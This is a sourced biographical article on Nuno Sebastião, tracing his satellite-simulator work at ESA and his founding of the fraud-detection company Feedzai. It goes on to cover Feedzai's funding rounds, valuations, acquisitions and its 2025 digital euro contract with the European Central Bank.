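# Nuno Sebastião: from European Space Agency engineer to chief executive of Feedzai

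## Education and satellite simulation work at the European Space Agency, to 2010

Nuno Sebastião is a Portuguese software engineer and the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Feedzai. The company sells banks and payment firms software that looks for fraud in payments as they happen, as well as tools for uncovering money laundering. The core of such fraud software is a machine-learning model that gives each payment a fraud score, which is a number for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. A legitimate payment or customer that the system flags is called a false positive. Feedzai has raised capital by selling new shares to investors in funding rounds, which are usually named Series A, Series B and so on. A round in 2021 made it a unicorn, a privately held start-up valued at US$1 billion or more. Before Feedzai, Sebastião worked on software that simulates satellites.

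### Studies and first jobs

He studied computer engineering at the University of Coimbra and graduated in 2001. The most detailed outline of the next nine years is Stackforce's *Nuno Sebastiao*, a scraped copy of a CV on a recruitment site. According to the CV he spent most of 2002 at the consulting firm Deloitte, working on data systems for banks, and then two years, from January 2003 to January 2005, at the Portuguese company Critical Software, on data systems for aerospace. A scraped CV is weak evidence, but other accounts fit this one. CompassList's *Nuno Sebastião*, a founder profile, gives three years in total for the two consulting jobs, and the business database entry Zonebourse's *Nuno Jorge da Cruz Sebastião* has the same graduation year. (All of them may of course go back to the same CV.)

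Sources give two names for his first company. The CV lists him as founder and chief executive of Oristeba from March 2005 to October 2006. FF News' *Nuno Sebastião*, a short biography, gives the same title and adds that the firm pioneered software validation for aerospace. The Lisbon Challenge's *Nuno Sebastião*, a mentor's biography from a start-up programme, lists him as a co-founder of Evolve Space Solutions and does not mention Oristeba.

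Another entrepreneur, Ricardo Marvão, is linked to both Oristeba Space Services and Evolve Space Solutions. In May 2010 the Portuguese newspaper Jornal i (2010) profiled him as chief executive of Oristeba, which he had founded in 2004 and which had won contracts from the European Space Agency (ESA). WISH's *Ricardo Marvao*, a speaker's biography, describes him as co-founder and chief executive of Evolve, also since 2004 and also with ESA as a client. The Portuguese technology company Novabase bought all of Evolvespace in the spring of 2011, according to Novabase's *Quarterly Report* (2011). Marvão could have run two space-software firms of the same age for the same customer, but it is much more likely that a single firm changed its name, probably after May 2010. An entry in the company register would settle this. It is also safer to call Sebastião a "co-founder" than a "founder", because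 Jornal i credits Marvão alone, Zonebourse lists both men, and Sebastião's own CV gives a start date of 2005.

Sebastião went to ESA in November 2006 through Contacto, a Portuguese programme of work placements abroad. In an interview with the magazine Visão, he recalled wanting to go to Silicon Valley and hardly knowing what ESA was. The energy company EDP, an investor in Feedzai, reprinted part of the interview in *Feedzai* in October 2021. From 2007 to 2009 he also took the executive MBA at London Business School, a degree for people who work while they study, and used it to work on the idea for his own business.

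It is doubtful that he holds a second MBA. EDP credits him with two, one from England and one from the United States, and CompassList identifies the American school as UCLA. His CV lists an "MBA — Entrepreneurship" at UCLA's Anderson School of Management, but the entry begins and ends in January 2008. Even if January is only a placeholder for the whole year, 2008 fell in the middle of his London degree and his job in Germany. That leaves no room for a full American MBA, though an exchange term or a block of elective courses would fit. Feedzai's official biography, *Nuno Sebastião*, lists only the London degree.

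### What an operational simulator does

Sebastião worked at the European Space Operations Centre (ESOC) in Darmstadt, Germany, from which ESA controls its missions. According to the CV, he was responsible for developing the centre's "Simulator Infrastructure Product", the common software underlying its operational simulators.

Flight controllers use an operational simulator to learn to fly a spacecraft before it is finished. Pantoquilho's *Testing and Validating Operational Spacecraft Simulators* describes how ESOC handled this around 2010. The simulator imitates the spacecraft and its links to the ground closely enough that the flight control team can write procedures and make mistakes without risking the spacecraft itself.

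When a controller in training sends a command to switch on a heater, it leaves the mission control system, the same software the team will use in flight, and passes through models of the ground station's encoding equipment and the radio link. It then reaches ESOC's emulator, a program that behaves like the spacecraft's processor and runs the actual flight software, unmodified. The flight software switches on a simulated heater. Other models calculate the effects, such as the drain on the power supply and the rise in temperature, and track the spacecraft's position and motion. The flight software reads the resulting values as if they came from real sensors and packs them into telemetry, the stream of measurements a spacecraft sends home. The ground models then deliver the telemetry to the controller's screen.

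ESOC wanted the simulated telemetry to match the real spacecraft's as closely as possible. Users could also simulate failures in the spacecraft or the ground equipment, and training officers did so during the simulations campaign, which began about six months before launch. The simulator stayed in use throughout the mission for rehearsing manoeuvres, testing software patches and investigating faults.

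Work on a simulator typically started three years before launch, when the spacecraft's design, flight software and list of commands were all still changing, and every change could force another in the simulator. Outside companies wrote the code and delivered it in instalments. ESOC allowed about four months to test each instalment. The technical officer, the ESA employee who managed the contract, had one month, and the flight controllers had three. Only the flight controllers knew the spacecraft well enough to notice when a model behaved wrongly.

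### SIMSAT, SMP2 and the reference architecture

*Specification of Generic Software Requirements for Operational Simulators* (Sarkarati, Spada and colleagues, 2008) lists ESOC simulators in maintenance for nine missions, in development for five and planned for nine more. A different team wrote the requirements for each mission, so user commands and log messages differed for no good reason, and teams had no obvious way to pass on what they learned. The remedy was to share as much as possible across missions, at three levels.

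The lowest is SIMSAT, the simulation engine. It schedules the models' operations, records events and provides the screens from which users steer a run. ESOC also kept generic models that every mission needs, including orbit and environment, spacecraft dynamics, ground stations and processor emulators. Sebastião did not invent SIMSAT, which was in use at ESOC well before he arrived. *Designing a Simulation Environment fit for the next ten years* (Ingenito, Fritzen and colleagues, 2019 or later) says it had been in service there for more than 20 years. The whole suite, SIMULUS, had grown to about two million lines of code by 2017, according to *Evolution of the Operation Simulator Infrastructure at ESOC* (Steele and Reggestad, 2017).

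A battery model that one company writes for its own simulation engine may be useless in another's. ESA therefore started a standard called Simulation Model Portability in 1999. Its second version, SMP2, prescribes how a model exposes its data and operations, so that any compliant engine can load it and connect it to other models. In *How SMP Suits the Needs for the European Space Sector*, Reggestad and Walsh named engines besides SIMSAT that supported the standard, at the French space agency and at the manufacturer Astrium.

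SMP2 does not define anything specific to spacecraft, so two models can both comply with it and still be incompatible, for example if the battery model supplies one quantity and the heater model expects another. ESOC's reference architecture, REFA, addressed this by fixing the interfaces between the usual subsystems and supplying basic models that developers could extend for a particular mission. ESA hoped for shorter and cheaper development, and for simulators that looked the same to their users whichever satellite they simulated.

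The programme for ESA's simulation workshop in October 2008, *Simulation for European Space Programmes (SESP2008)* (2008), lists "N. Sebastiao" and "N. Lindman" as conveners of the panel on reference architectures on the afternoon of 8 October. It gives only an initial and no employer, but the panel's subject and date closely match Sebastião's job. The other convener was evidently Niklas Lindman, whom Walsh, Wijnands and colleagues place at ESTEC, ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands. The panel had seven talks in an hour and forty minutes, including two on the approaches of the companies Spacebel and Astrium. The last was the talk by Sarkarati and colleagues on common requirements.

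ESOC used the work on a real mission soon after he left. At the next workshop, in September 2010, engineers from ESOC and the contractor VEGA presented the simulator for Swarm, a three-satellite mission, as ESOC's first based on REFA and fully on SMP2. Their summary is in ESA's *Modelling and Simulation Standards* (2010). In 2013, Reggestad and Walsh wrote that several European organisations had developed their own reference architectures and that reuse between them was still "problematic".

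Convening that panel suggests that he had a recognised place in the field, but it does not show who designed what. London Business School's *3 lessons from an aerospace engineer turned entrepreneur* says he "spearheaded" the simulation infrastructure. He is not listed as an author on the 2008 requirements talk or on the 2010 papers about Swarm and the reference architectures, so this is best read as a claim about management. Portugal Space's *Unicorns in Space* gives a more modest account in a biographical note, possibly his own, beneath his 2022 article about Neuraspace, his later space company. It says he started out as a "technical officer" who worked on ground segment simulation software.

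ESA's *Portuguese bank* (2014) traces Feedzai's anti-fraud system to the founders' experience at ESOC. A longer ESA article, *Space simulation technologies inspire anti-fraud systems on Earth* (2014), describes how Sebastião and Paulo Marques, an ESA consultant who later co-founded Feedzai, used clusters of computers to create virtual satellites. According to the article, satellite simulation and anti-fraud software both process a great deal of data in real time and have to recognise what is out of the ordinary.

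The first parallel is convincing. The second is weaker, since a simulator produces telemetry, including faults, while the controllers and their control system detect those faults. According to the ESA article, the methods also differ. Fixed rules work for a spacecraft, where a sudden change of temperature always means trouble, but a bank has to learn what is normal for each customer. ESA's technology transfer office, whose head appears in the article, also had an interest in a good spin-off story.

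### Rosetta and other claims

The best-known claim about his ESA years concerns Rosetta, the probe that reached a comet in 2014. According to London Business School, his work on the simulation infrastructure helped "to advance" the mission. He cannot have helped build the probe or prepare its launch, because Rosetta left Earth in March 2004, more than two and a half years before he joined ESA. Sarkarati and colleagues reported that its simulator was under maintenance in 2008.

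A weaker version of the claim could be true. Rosetta was still on its way to the comet throughout his time at ESOC, so its controllers would have kept using their simulator, and improvements to the shared software may have reached them. But the same would apply to Mars Express, Venus Express and the other missions in the maintenance column, and the ESA documents don't link him to Rosetta in particular.

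Sources differ on how long Sebastião stayed at ESA. In the Visão interview he spoke of seven years there and, a few sentences later, of a "fabulous experience for three years". His CV gives three years and four months, CompassList gives 2006 to 2010, and London Business School also has him leaving in 2010. The ESA post surely lasted a little over three years. When he said seven, he may have been counting all his time in the space business, since he began working on aerospace systems at Critical Software in January 2003, just over seven years before March 2010. This is a guess, and EDP's article does not explain the difference.

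London Business School, where he studied, also calls him ESA's "youngest ever product manager". He started university in 1996, so he was probably in his late twenties when he took the job, which is young for such a post. But the school does not give his age or those of other product managers, and "product manager" may not have been an ESA grade. No other source appears to support the claim.

The claim that Sebastião was the first Portuguese citizen to rise so high at ESA comes from Sebastião himself. According to EDP's English version of the interview, he did so in 2006 as manager of "the entire operations control software", with a huge budget and hundreds of people. Portugal had joined ESA only in 2000, so it would not be surprising if he was the first Portuguese citizen in some particular post. The scope of the job is more doubtful, because Pantoquilho lists the simulator as one of three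 main systems that ESOC prepared for each mission, alongside the control and planning systems, and both the CV and the Portugal Space biography confine his work to simulation. Some of the exaggeration may come from the translation. Companies under contract did much of the programming, so most of the hundreds of people may have been contractors' staff.

### Why he left

Sebastião has given two accounts of his departure, which differ more in tone than in substance. In the one he gave Visão, he complained that being Portuguese opened no doors at ESA for an ambitious person, because "the whole thing revolves around quotas for countries", and the top managers were all German, Italian, French and Spanish. He said someone even suggested that he marry a German woman to get the nationality. He called such organisations ossified and said they managed much of their money poorly. This is one former employee's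 view, given after his own company had become a success, and EDP printed it without a reply from ESA. It is also a little hard to reconcile with his pride in having risen so far, though he could have been promoted once and still seen little chance of rising further.

In the account for London Business School, he took a risk by giving up a "cushy job" for "a wild idea", and everyone told him he was crazy. According to the school, he graduated with no firm plan, only a wish to shake up some industry. He had told Visão much the same, saying he had wanted to build something in engineering since 2007. He could well have felt both the frustration and the ambition. He left ESA and started at Feedzai in March 2010, according to his CV, and went looking for investors.

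## The founding and growth of Feedzai, 2010 to 2021

Feedzai began as coursework for Sebastião's MBA, in a second-year project where he tried out his business ideas. London Business School's *LBS Alumnus founded Feedzai raises $200M at over $1B valuation* quotes Keith Willey, who supervised the project, recalling the result as "a software platform looking for a market". By then, Willey was on Feedzai's board.

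TopMBA's *Fighting Fraud with a London Business School Alumnus* gives a neater account, in which Feedzai was already "a concept to fight fraud" in 2007. This is probably hindsight, because the company still hoped to sell its software to American energy firms in 2011, and Willey had no obvious reason to invent a story in which the product had no market.

### The three founders

Sebastião's co-founders, Paulo Marques and Pedro Bizarro, both taught at the University of Coimbra's Faculty of Sciences and Technology. They were also visiting faculty at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, through its research and teaching partnership with Portugal. Marques went first, for a semester of research, and became the first director on the Portuguese side of the partnership's master's in software engineering. CMU Portugal, which runs the partnership, counts Feedzai as the first start-up created under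 it.

Sebastião had managed software at ESA and helped to run one small company. He told TopMBA that London Business School had given him access to venture capital around the world. So the research background came mainly from the two academics, and the product management and fundraising from him.

### Registered in 2008, launched in 2011

Published founding dates run from 2008 to 2011, and there is something behind each of them.

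The best evidence for the legal founding date is Diário da República's *Despacho n.º 6547/2019* (2019), a ministerial order in Portugal's official gazette. It describes Feedzai as a spin-off of the University of Coimbra, incorporated in 2008. The order approved a contract between Feedzai and the state, so officials had good reason to get the company's legal details right, though the order is not an extract from the company register. Zonebourse also lists Sebastião as head of the Portuguese company since 2008. CMU Portugal describes him as an ESA engineer at the time of the founding, which would rule out any date after March 2010.

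London Business School, in an earlier profile, and FT Partners, the investment bank that advised Feedzai on its 2021 round, both gave 2009 as the founding year. The date may come from Sebastião's MBA, which he finished that year. The investment firm Armilar Venture Partners lists two of its funds as Feedzai investors, one with the year 2009 and the other with 2011. Other accounts have the first outside money arriving in 2011, so 2009 could be the year of the fund rather than of the investment.

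Sebastião started working at Feedzai full-time in 2010, which CompassList places "before its official launch". Feedzai's official biography of him and most later accounts give 2011 instead, presumably because of the launch.

*The Potential of Unicorns* (Ribeiro, 2023), a master's thesis in finance, reprints Feedzai's accounts for 2011 to 2015 and 2019 to 2022. The 2011 balance sheet carries forward a loss of just €6.39 from earlier years, so until then the company had either done very little or almost exactly broken even. This fits the most sensible reading, which is that the founders registered Feedzai in 2008, Sebastião made it his job in 2010, and it launched in 2011.

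### From energy to bank cards

The founders spent about two years deciding what the company would do. According to EDP, they tried utilities, telecoms and health before turning to fraud detection. EDP began following Feedzai in 2010 because the software might have uses in the energy industry, and it invested after a successful trial.

The University of Texas's IC² Institute, which helped Feedzai enter the American market, describes the switch in *Global Startup Program company Feedzai wins European tech award* (2016). Feedzai joined the institute's programme in 2011 to sell data analysis to the US energy sector, but market research during the programme suggested that card fraud was a more lucrative and more accessible business. Feedzai then won its first American client in that field, Cardinal Commerce. The institute is advertising its own programme, but its dates agree with EDP's, since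 two years from March 2010 end in early 2012.

The same software could serve such different industries because it looked for anomalies in large amounts of data, whatever the data described. By February 2013 Feedzai was presenting itself as a fraud-prevention company, but the customer list that FinSMEs (2013) published that month still included Vodafone, Ericsson and Horizon Wind Energy as well as the payments firm SIBS.

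Sebastião also recalled a year without any sales, but it is unclear which year he meant. The accounts in Ribeiro's thesis show sales of €397,615 in 2011 and €1.08 million in 2012, and a growth rate of 161% for 2011 implies about €150,000 in 2010. Either the year without sales came before 2010, or he meant sales of the fraud product alone. Public grants brought in €351,951 in 2011, nearly as much as customers did, and without them the company would have made a loss.

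### How a payment gets its score

A bank that uses this kind of software runs each payment through it before approving the payment. The software compares the payment with the customer's history, using checks such as whether the amount is unusual, whether the customer has bought from the shop before, and how many payments were made with the card in the past hour.

A model then turns the answers into a fraud score. It has learned which combinations of answers tend to go with fraud from a large number of past payments, each labelled fraudulent or legitimate. The bank decides what to do at each score level. Typically it approves payments with low scores, blocks those with very high ones and sends the doubtful ones to a person. In the version Ribeiro describes, a fraud analyst sees risky payments on a screen, approves or rejects each one and has to give a reason. The bank can use those decisions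 as new training examples for the model.

When Feedzai launched its product in the United States in early 2014, it promised card issuers a separate behavioural profile for every cardholder, so that they would block fewer legitimate payments. A fixed rule that blocks every foreign payment above €500, by contrast, treats a frequent traveller the same as someone who never leaves Coimbra. FinSMEs reported another selling point, that the software could catch a new type of fraud the first time it occurred, while competitors typically updated their models twice a year.

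All this has to happen while the customer waits at the till. Feedzai (2021) advertised a time of three milliseconds or less. That figure doesn't measure how often the score is right.

Because fraud is rare, even a good detection system raises mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the fraud, which produces 800 correct alarms. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,000 legitimate payments, which produces 4,995 false alarms. Only about 14% of the 5,795 alarms are correct.

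Raising the detection rate to 90% would increase the share of correct alarms only to about 15%. If the bank instead kept the detection rate at 80% and halved the rate of false flags to 0.25%, the share would be about 24%, and about 2,500 fewer honest customers would have a card refused or get a phone call.

Sebastião made a similar point to TopMBA, saying that the biggest risk for businesses was harming loyal customers while trying to stop criminals. Feedzai claimed in 2021 that its approach found significantly more financial crime than older, often rule-based systems, with fewer false positives. It gave no rates for either, so the claim can't be checked with a calculation like this one.

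### The funding rounds

Feedzai announced its three largest funding rounds itself, in Feedzai (2015), Feedzai (2017) and the 2021 announcement. The best sources for the smaller rounds are the trade publications FinSMEs and Global Venturing, and a list that Ribeiro compiled from business databases.

| Date | Amount | Investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | US$2.3 million (seed) | EDP, Espírito Santo Ventures, Novabase Capital | Global Venturing |
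| February 2013 | US$2.4 million (Series A) | SAP Ventures, Data Collective | FinSMEs |
| May 2014 | US$4.16 million | Sapphire Ventures | Ribeiro |
| May 2015 | US$17.5 million (Series B) | Oak HC/FT (lead), Sapphire Ventures, Espírito Santo Ventures | Feedzai |
| October 2016 | Undisclosed | Citi Ventures | Global Venturing |
| October 2017 | US$50 million (including Series C) | An undisclosed investor, Sapphire Ventures | Feedzai |
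| March 2021 | US$200 million (Series D) | KKR (lead), Sapphire Ventures, Citi Ventures | Feedzai |

There are fewer investors here than names. SAP Ventures became Sapphire Ventures, and Espírito Santo Ventures became Armilar.

Sebastião's story of the early fundraising, which EDP reprinted from Visão, seems to combine two funding rounds. In his account, a venture investor liked his pitch and introduced him to friends by email. He then spent 15 days visiting venture firms on Sand Hill Road in Silicon Valley, and more than 20 investors turned him down. One agreed to invest after a ten-minute talk, others followed, and Feedzai had US$2 million from Sapphire, Espírito Santo Ventures, EDP and Novabase. But the last three invested in 2011, and Sapphire, under its old name, invested in 2013. The first American money came in the 2013 round, so the rejections probably came in the months before it,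 when Feedzai already had Portuguese backers.

Feedzai's accounts are consistent with the reported amounts. By the end of 2012, shareholders had paid in €1.48 million, or about US$2 million at the exchange rates of the time. In 2013 they added €1.83 million, about US$2.4 million. Together these come close to the US$4.3 million total that Feedzai gave at its American launch. Ribeiro's thesis lists US$4.5 million for 2011 alone, which must be too high. EDP, in its English text, calls the first US$2 million a "loan", but the money evidently went into shares, since the company owed lenders only about €46,000 at the end of 2011.

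Feedzai raised its first large round in 2015, and Oak HC/FT, an American fund for health and financial technology, appointed two people to the board. They were Patricia Kemp, a partner at the fund, and Jonathan Weiner, a co-founder of the payments conference Money20/20. Feedzai reported that it had analysed more than 18 billion transactions, worth more than US$760 billion, over the previous year. Its list of customers now included the payment processor First Data and no longer included the wind-power company.

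Feedzai planned to use the money raised in 2017 to reach 300 employees by the end of that year, more than double the number at the end of 2016. The company put its total funding at US$82 million, but on the same day SiliconANGLE (2017) reported more than US$76 million. The difference is probably Citi's 2016 investment, because the other rounds add up to US$76.4 million. That would make Citi's investment a little under US$6 million, though Ribeiro's list has US$10.5 million.

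The March 2021 round, of US$200 million, was more than twice as large as all the earlier ones together. KKR, an American investment firm, led it through a fund for growing technology companies. Feedzai said it would spend the money on expansion abroad, product development and its work with partner firms. Some of the money may never have reached the company. The round was worth roughly €170 million, but the Portuguese company's share capital and share premium grew by only €119 million in 2021. Existing shareholders often sell some of their own shares to the new investors in rounds of this size, which could account for the difference.

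### What the valuation shows

The 2021 announcement put Feedzai's value "well above $1 billion". Ribeiro, using the same business databases, gives a valuation of US$1.3 billion before the investment and US$1.5 billion after it. Such a valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. If the database figures are right, the investors paid US$200 million for about 13% of the company.

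A professional investor with access to the company's books was willing to buy a minority stake at a price that valued Feedzai at US$1.3 billion, but that doesn't mean anyone would have paid that much for the whole company. Investors in late rounds also tend to negotiate special rights, such as getting their money back first if the company is sold cheaply, which make their shares worth more than a founder's ordinary shares.

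The US$1.3 billion valuation reflected the growth KKR expected rather than Feedzai's profits. It was about 33 times the Portuguese company's 2020 sales of €33.3 million. The company made a pre-tax profit of only €31,738 that year, after a loss of €17.5 million in 2019, and it lost €11.9 million in 2021. These accounts may leave out some sales by foreign subsidiaries.

Ribeiro argues that the price KKR paid was too high. In the thesis, Ribeiro forecasts the cash that Feedzai will generate, discounts it for time and risk, and values the company at €764 million. The conclusion gives a figure of €724 million, based on slightly lower long-term growth. Both figures are well below KKR's price.

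The argument is reasonable, but the €764 million estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Only 5% of it comes from 2023 to 2027, which the thesis forecasts in detail, and the rest comes from later years. If the discount rate and the long-term growth rate each move by one percentage point, the estimate can range from €568 million to €1.15 billion, and the top of that range is about what KKR paid. One of the main tables also places the operating results a year later than the accounts in the annex do, although this probably makes little difference to the forecast. Ribeiro was comparing a 2023 estimate with a price from early 2021, when interest rates were much lower and investors were paying more for technology companies.

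### Coimbra and California

Feedzai opened an American subsidiary in Redwood City, California, at the time of the 2013 round, and Sebastião moved from Portugal to the United States to hire its staff. By 2015 the company was issuing its announcements from nearby San Mateo.

Sources have disagreed ever since about where Feedzai has its headquarters. Global Venturing called it "US-based", FT Partners placed its headquarters in San Mateo, and London Business School wrote that it had started in Portugal but was now based in California. According to the copy of Sebastião's own CV on Stackforce, Feedzai established its "corporate headquarters" in the United States in 2013. But according to EDP, Sebastião kept the headquarters in Coimbra, although some American investors asked him to move them.

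Feedzai is legally a Coimbra company. The 2019 order and a Portuguese state transparency portal in 2026 both list the city as its seat. FinSMEs described the American business in 2013 as wholly owned by the Coimbra company, and the Portuguese company's balance sheet shows that it received much of the 2021 money. But Sebastião moved to California to build a sales team, so he was running at least part of the company from there. "Corporate headquarters" on his CV may have meant only that, and the term would have sounded better to American customers.

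In EDP's view, some things took Feedzai longer because of this stubbornness. Sebastião told the newspaper Eco that he had "very stubbornly" wanted to do the 2021 deal from Portugal with a Portuguese team. Everyone on Feedzai's side, including the lawyers, was Portuguese, and the investors' people came from San Francisco, New York and London.

Feedzai also benefited from staying in Portugal. A contract that ministers approved in 2019 gave it state support for a research project of about €11.6 million, to build a new platform and products for detecting fraud at banks and insurers. Feedzai would probably not have qualified if it had moved its engineers to California, because the government expected 42 new research jobs and a large rise in exports in return. According to Diário da República, Feedzai's exports were expected to pass €88 million in 2021. The Portuguese company's total sales that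 year were €43.5 million, about half that amount.

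## Feedzai after the KKR round and his roles outside it

On the day Feedzai announced the KKR round in March 2021, ECO News asked Sebastião whether the company would go public next. He left the question open. In the interview, *I have an obligation to provide liquidity to investors*, he accepted that he owed his investors a way to sell their shares, which could be an ordinary listing or a merger with a SPAC, a shell company that goes public in order to take over a private firm. He said he did not intend to sell Feedzai while he was there, because he would lose control over whether its research stayed in Portugal. He also pointed to his new heads of finance, marketing and legal affairs, two of whom had worked at listed companies. In October 2025 Feedzai was still raising money from private investors.

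### Revelock and an expensive year

Feedzai's first acquisition, in 2021, was Revelock, a specialist in behavioural biometrics, which recognises users by how they type and move. A thief with a stolen password can log in to an account, but will probably type at a different rhythm and handle the phone differently from the account's owner. The software compares each session with the customer's earlier ones, so it can flag the session before the thief tries to move any money. The purchase suited RiskOps, the name Feedzai introduced that year for handling fraud, money laundering and other financial risks on one platform.

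The accounts in Ribeiro's thesis suggest that Feedzai paid a fairly modest price for Revelock. The Portuguese company's investment in subsidiaries rose from about €73,000 to €16.5 million during 2021, most likely because of the acquisition. Feedzai may have paid mostly in shares, since its share capital and share premium grew by €14 million more than the cash it received for new shares. It received only €105 million in cash for those shares, which makes it more likely that existing shareholders sold some of theirs in the KKR round.

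In 2022 the Portuguese company's sales grew by 26% to €54.8 million, but its spending on outside services and supplies rose from €29.7 million to €48.9 million. Its loss before tax was €11.8 million, almost the same as the year before. Ribeiro shows a net loss of only €2.2 million, and a tax credit accounts for most of the difference. Feedzai also recorded €16.9 million of its own development work as an asset, which kept that amount out of the year's loss.

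Feedzai began 2022 with €96.5 million in cash and ended it with €53.5 million. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted about 15 months, though the foreign subsidiaries may have held more.

Feedzai cut jobs in January 2023. Finextra's *Feedzai cuts workforce amid ‘restructuring’*, which relied on unnamed sources, described brief calls from HR between 9 and 13 January. Those affected lost access to the company's systems immediately. The cuts affected teams in several countries, but Finextra could not establish how many people lost their jobs. A single anonymous source said that Sebastião had told an all-staff meeting a month earlier that performance was strong and nobody needed to worry about their job. Feedzai had not responded when Finextra published the article. Sales were growing, so Sebastião could have been right about performance even though the company had an obvious reason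 to save money.

Fifteen months later, Feedzai (2024) reported positive free cash flow for its 2024 fiscal year, meaning that more cash came in than it spent on operations and investment. It also reported 88% growth in behavioural biometrics and an expanded contract with a large European bank, worth US$100 million over several years. The announcement did not include total revenue or profit. Any positive cash flow would be a big improvement on the outflow of about €42 million in 2022, but advance payments from a few large customers can also raise a single year's figure.

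Feedzai has continued to draw on public funding. Portugal's transparency portal shows that the company had received all of its €6.16 million in EU recovery funding by February 2026. The portal also lists another €8.61 million across six projects under the earlier Portugal 2020 programme.

Payment networks have also become customers or partners. Feedzai agreed to use Mastercard's cryptocurrency data to spot scam payments to crypto exchanges (Mastercard, 2023). The French payment processor STET adopted Feedzai's fraud system for card payments in 2024. Liang (2026) reported in *Feedzai to help secure Canada's real-time payments launch* that Canada's new instant payment system would use Feedzai's risk scores.

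### Demyst and the price of US$100 million

Feedzai announced its second acquisition, Demyst, in April 2025. The Australian Mark Hookey founded Demyst in 2010, and it is based in New York. According to FT Partners, it gives customers access to more than 100 data providers through a single connection.

Outside data matters most when someone opens an account. The bank has no payment history for the customer, so it has to check identity records, credit files and other sources, each with its own supplier and format. Demyst's platform, Zonic, lets bank staff set up a sequence of these checks with less help from programmers. Better checks could also keep out "mules", people whose accounts criminals use to pass on stolen money. In the announcement, reprinted by FF News as *Global Financial Crime Prevention Leader Feedzai Acquires Demyst*, Sebastião described the purchase as part of Feedzai's evolution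 "from a data consumer to a data provider".

Feedzai did not disclose the price it paid for Demyst. ECO News' *Portuguese unicorn Feedzai buys Australian company Demyst for 100 million dollars* (2025) gave about US$100 million, citing people familiar with the deal, while Finovate's *Feedzai Raises $75 Million; Partners with ECB to Safeguard Digital Euro* gave US$157 million. These are probably the same price in different currencies, because US$100 million was worth about 157 million Australian dollars that month.

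Even the lower figure is large for a company that had €53.5 million in cash at the end of 2022. Feedzai may have paid partly in its own shares, as it seems to have done for Revelock.

### The 2025 funding round

On 2 October 2025 Feedzai announced a funding round of approximately US$75 million (€64 million) from three new investors, Lince Capital, Iberis Capital and Explorer Investments, and two existing ones, Oxy Capital and Buenavista Equity Partners. Feedzai (2025) put the company's value at "more than $2 billion". The law firm PLMJ (2025), which advised all five, gave the same valuation and said the money came from new funds that the investors manage.

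Feedzai was worth US$1.5 billion after the 2021 investment, according to the databases Ribeiro used. Growth from there to US$2 billion is between 6% and 7% a year, and part of it is the new money. The value of each share will have grown more slowly still if Feedzai issued shares to pay for Demyst. Given how far technology valuations fell after 2021, this is a respectable but not spectacular result for KKR.

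The new valuation is also weaker evidence of Feedzai's worth than the old one. The investors put in less than 4% of the company's stated value, compared with about 13% in 2021, and none of the American firms from the KKR round appears among them. KKR did not help to set the new price, but that doesn't show that it has sold its shares or thinks the price too high.

Feedzai also claimed in its announcement that it protects "more than 70 billion in annualized payment volume", which sounds like a sum of money. SiliconANGLE's *Feedzai raises $75M at $2B valuation* (2025) reports, more plausibly, that the company processes 70 billion events a year and secures US$8 trillion in payments.

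### Who runs the company

Sebastião is still chairman and chief executive, and Bizarro is chief science officer, according to Feedzai's leadership page in August 2026. The page does not list Marques, who is now a "Technical Fellow". Feedzai's *Paulo Marques* says he was chief technology officer for 13 years, "since its inception".

When Marques stepped down depends on when Feedzai began. Thirteen years would end in 2021 if counted from its registration in 2008, or in 2024 if counted from its launch in 2011. The best guess is late 2021 or 2022, since The Org's *Paulo Marques* dates his work for the company from November 2008 and CompassList's *Paulo Marques* has him there full-time from 2009. CompassList still called him chief technology officer after Feedzai became a unicorn in March 2021, so he did not step down before then. He is also a scientific director of CMU Portugal.

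Other people now hold the finance, marketing and legal posts that Sebastião talked about filling in 2021. When Feedzai appointed its current finance chief, David Larson, it said his experience with mergers would help the company become "a consolidator in the industry".

Feedzai had more than 600 employees in April 2025, according to ECO News, about as many as in early 2022. Its official biography of Sebastião gives "close to 800", which may be more recent.

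### The digital euro agreement

In October 2025 the European Central Bank chose suppliers for five parts of the digital euro, the electronic form of central bank money it is preparing. It chose Feedzai for risk and fraud management, with the consulting firm PwC as Feedzai's subcontractor.

Banks and other payment providers will distribute the digital euro and deal with its users. When a customer makes an online payment, the provider will send a request to a central service. Feedzai's software will calculate a fraud score from data about payments across the system and return it immediately. According to American Banker's *Europe's central bank taps Feedzai for digital euro fraud shield*, providers will have to consider the score alongside their own checks, but they will decide whether to approve or decline the payment.

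A central service can detect patterns that no single bank can. Suppose ten people at ten banks each send €400 to the same account within an hour. Each payment looks ordinary to the bank sending it, but the central system can detect that ten strangers are paying one account, a pattern typical of a scam. In principle it can do this using a code that stays the same for each account instead of people's names, and the ECB plans to replace names with codes of this kind. Feedzai would also analyse payments that have already gone through, to help providers find fraud they missed.

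One drawback is that changing banks may not help an honest customer whose central score is wrong, because the next provider has to consider a score from the same system.

Feedzai (2025) reported that the agreement has an estimated value of €79.1 million and a maximum of €237.3 million, but neither sum is guaranteed. The framework agreement sets the terms for any work the ECB orders later, but does not commit it to ordering any. It involves no payment at this stage, and its scope can change with the legislation (ECB, 2025). The ECB will send its requests to Feedzai first and approach the second-ranked firm, Capgemini, only if necessary.

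American Banker reports an initial term of four years, which could be extended to as many as 15. If the estimated €79.1 million covered only the first four years, it would come to nearly €20 million a year, more than a third of Feedzai's 2022 sales. Over 15 years it would be about €5 million a year. PwC will take a share in either case. The prestige may matter as much to Feedzai as the money. Sebastião called the selection "both an honor and a responsibility".

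The ECB will decide whether to issue the digital euro only after the EU has adopted the necessary law. The European Parliament's economic committee approved its negotiating position on 23 June 2026, by 43 votes to 14 with one abstention, according to Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation*. The committee's text would cap each person's holdings so that people do not empty their bank accounts into digital euros. A supplier from Coimbra fits well with one of the project's aims, which is to make the euro area less dependent on American credit cards, as BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) reported.

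On 9 July the full Parliament backed talks with the EU's member governments, over objections from two right-wing groups. Bonini (2026), in *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'*, gave 13 July as the starting date for the talks. The institutions hoped to adopt the law before the end of 2026, and Euronews' *Digitaler Euro* (2026) reported that the currency could arrive by 2029. Development should take about two years, which leaves little room for delay.

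### Neuraspace

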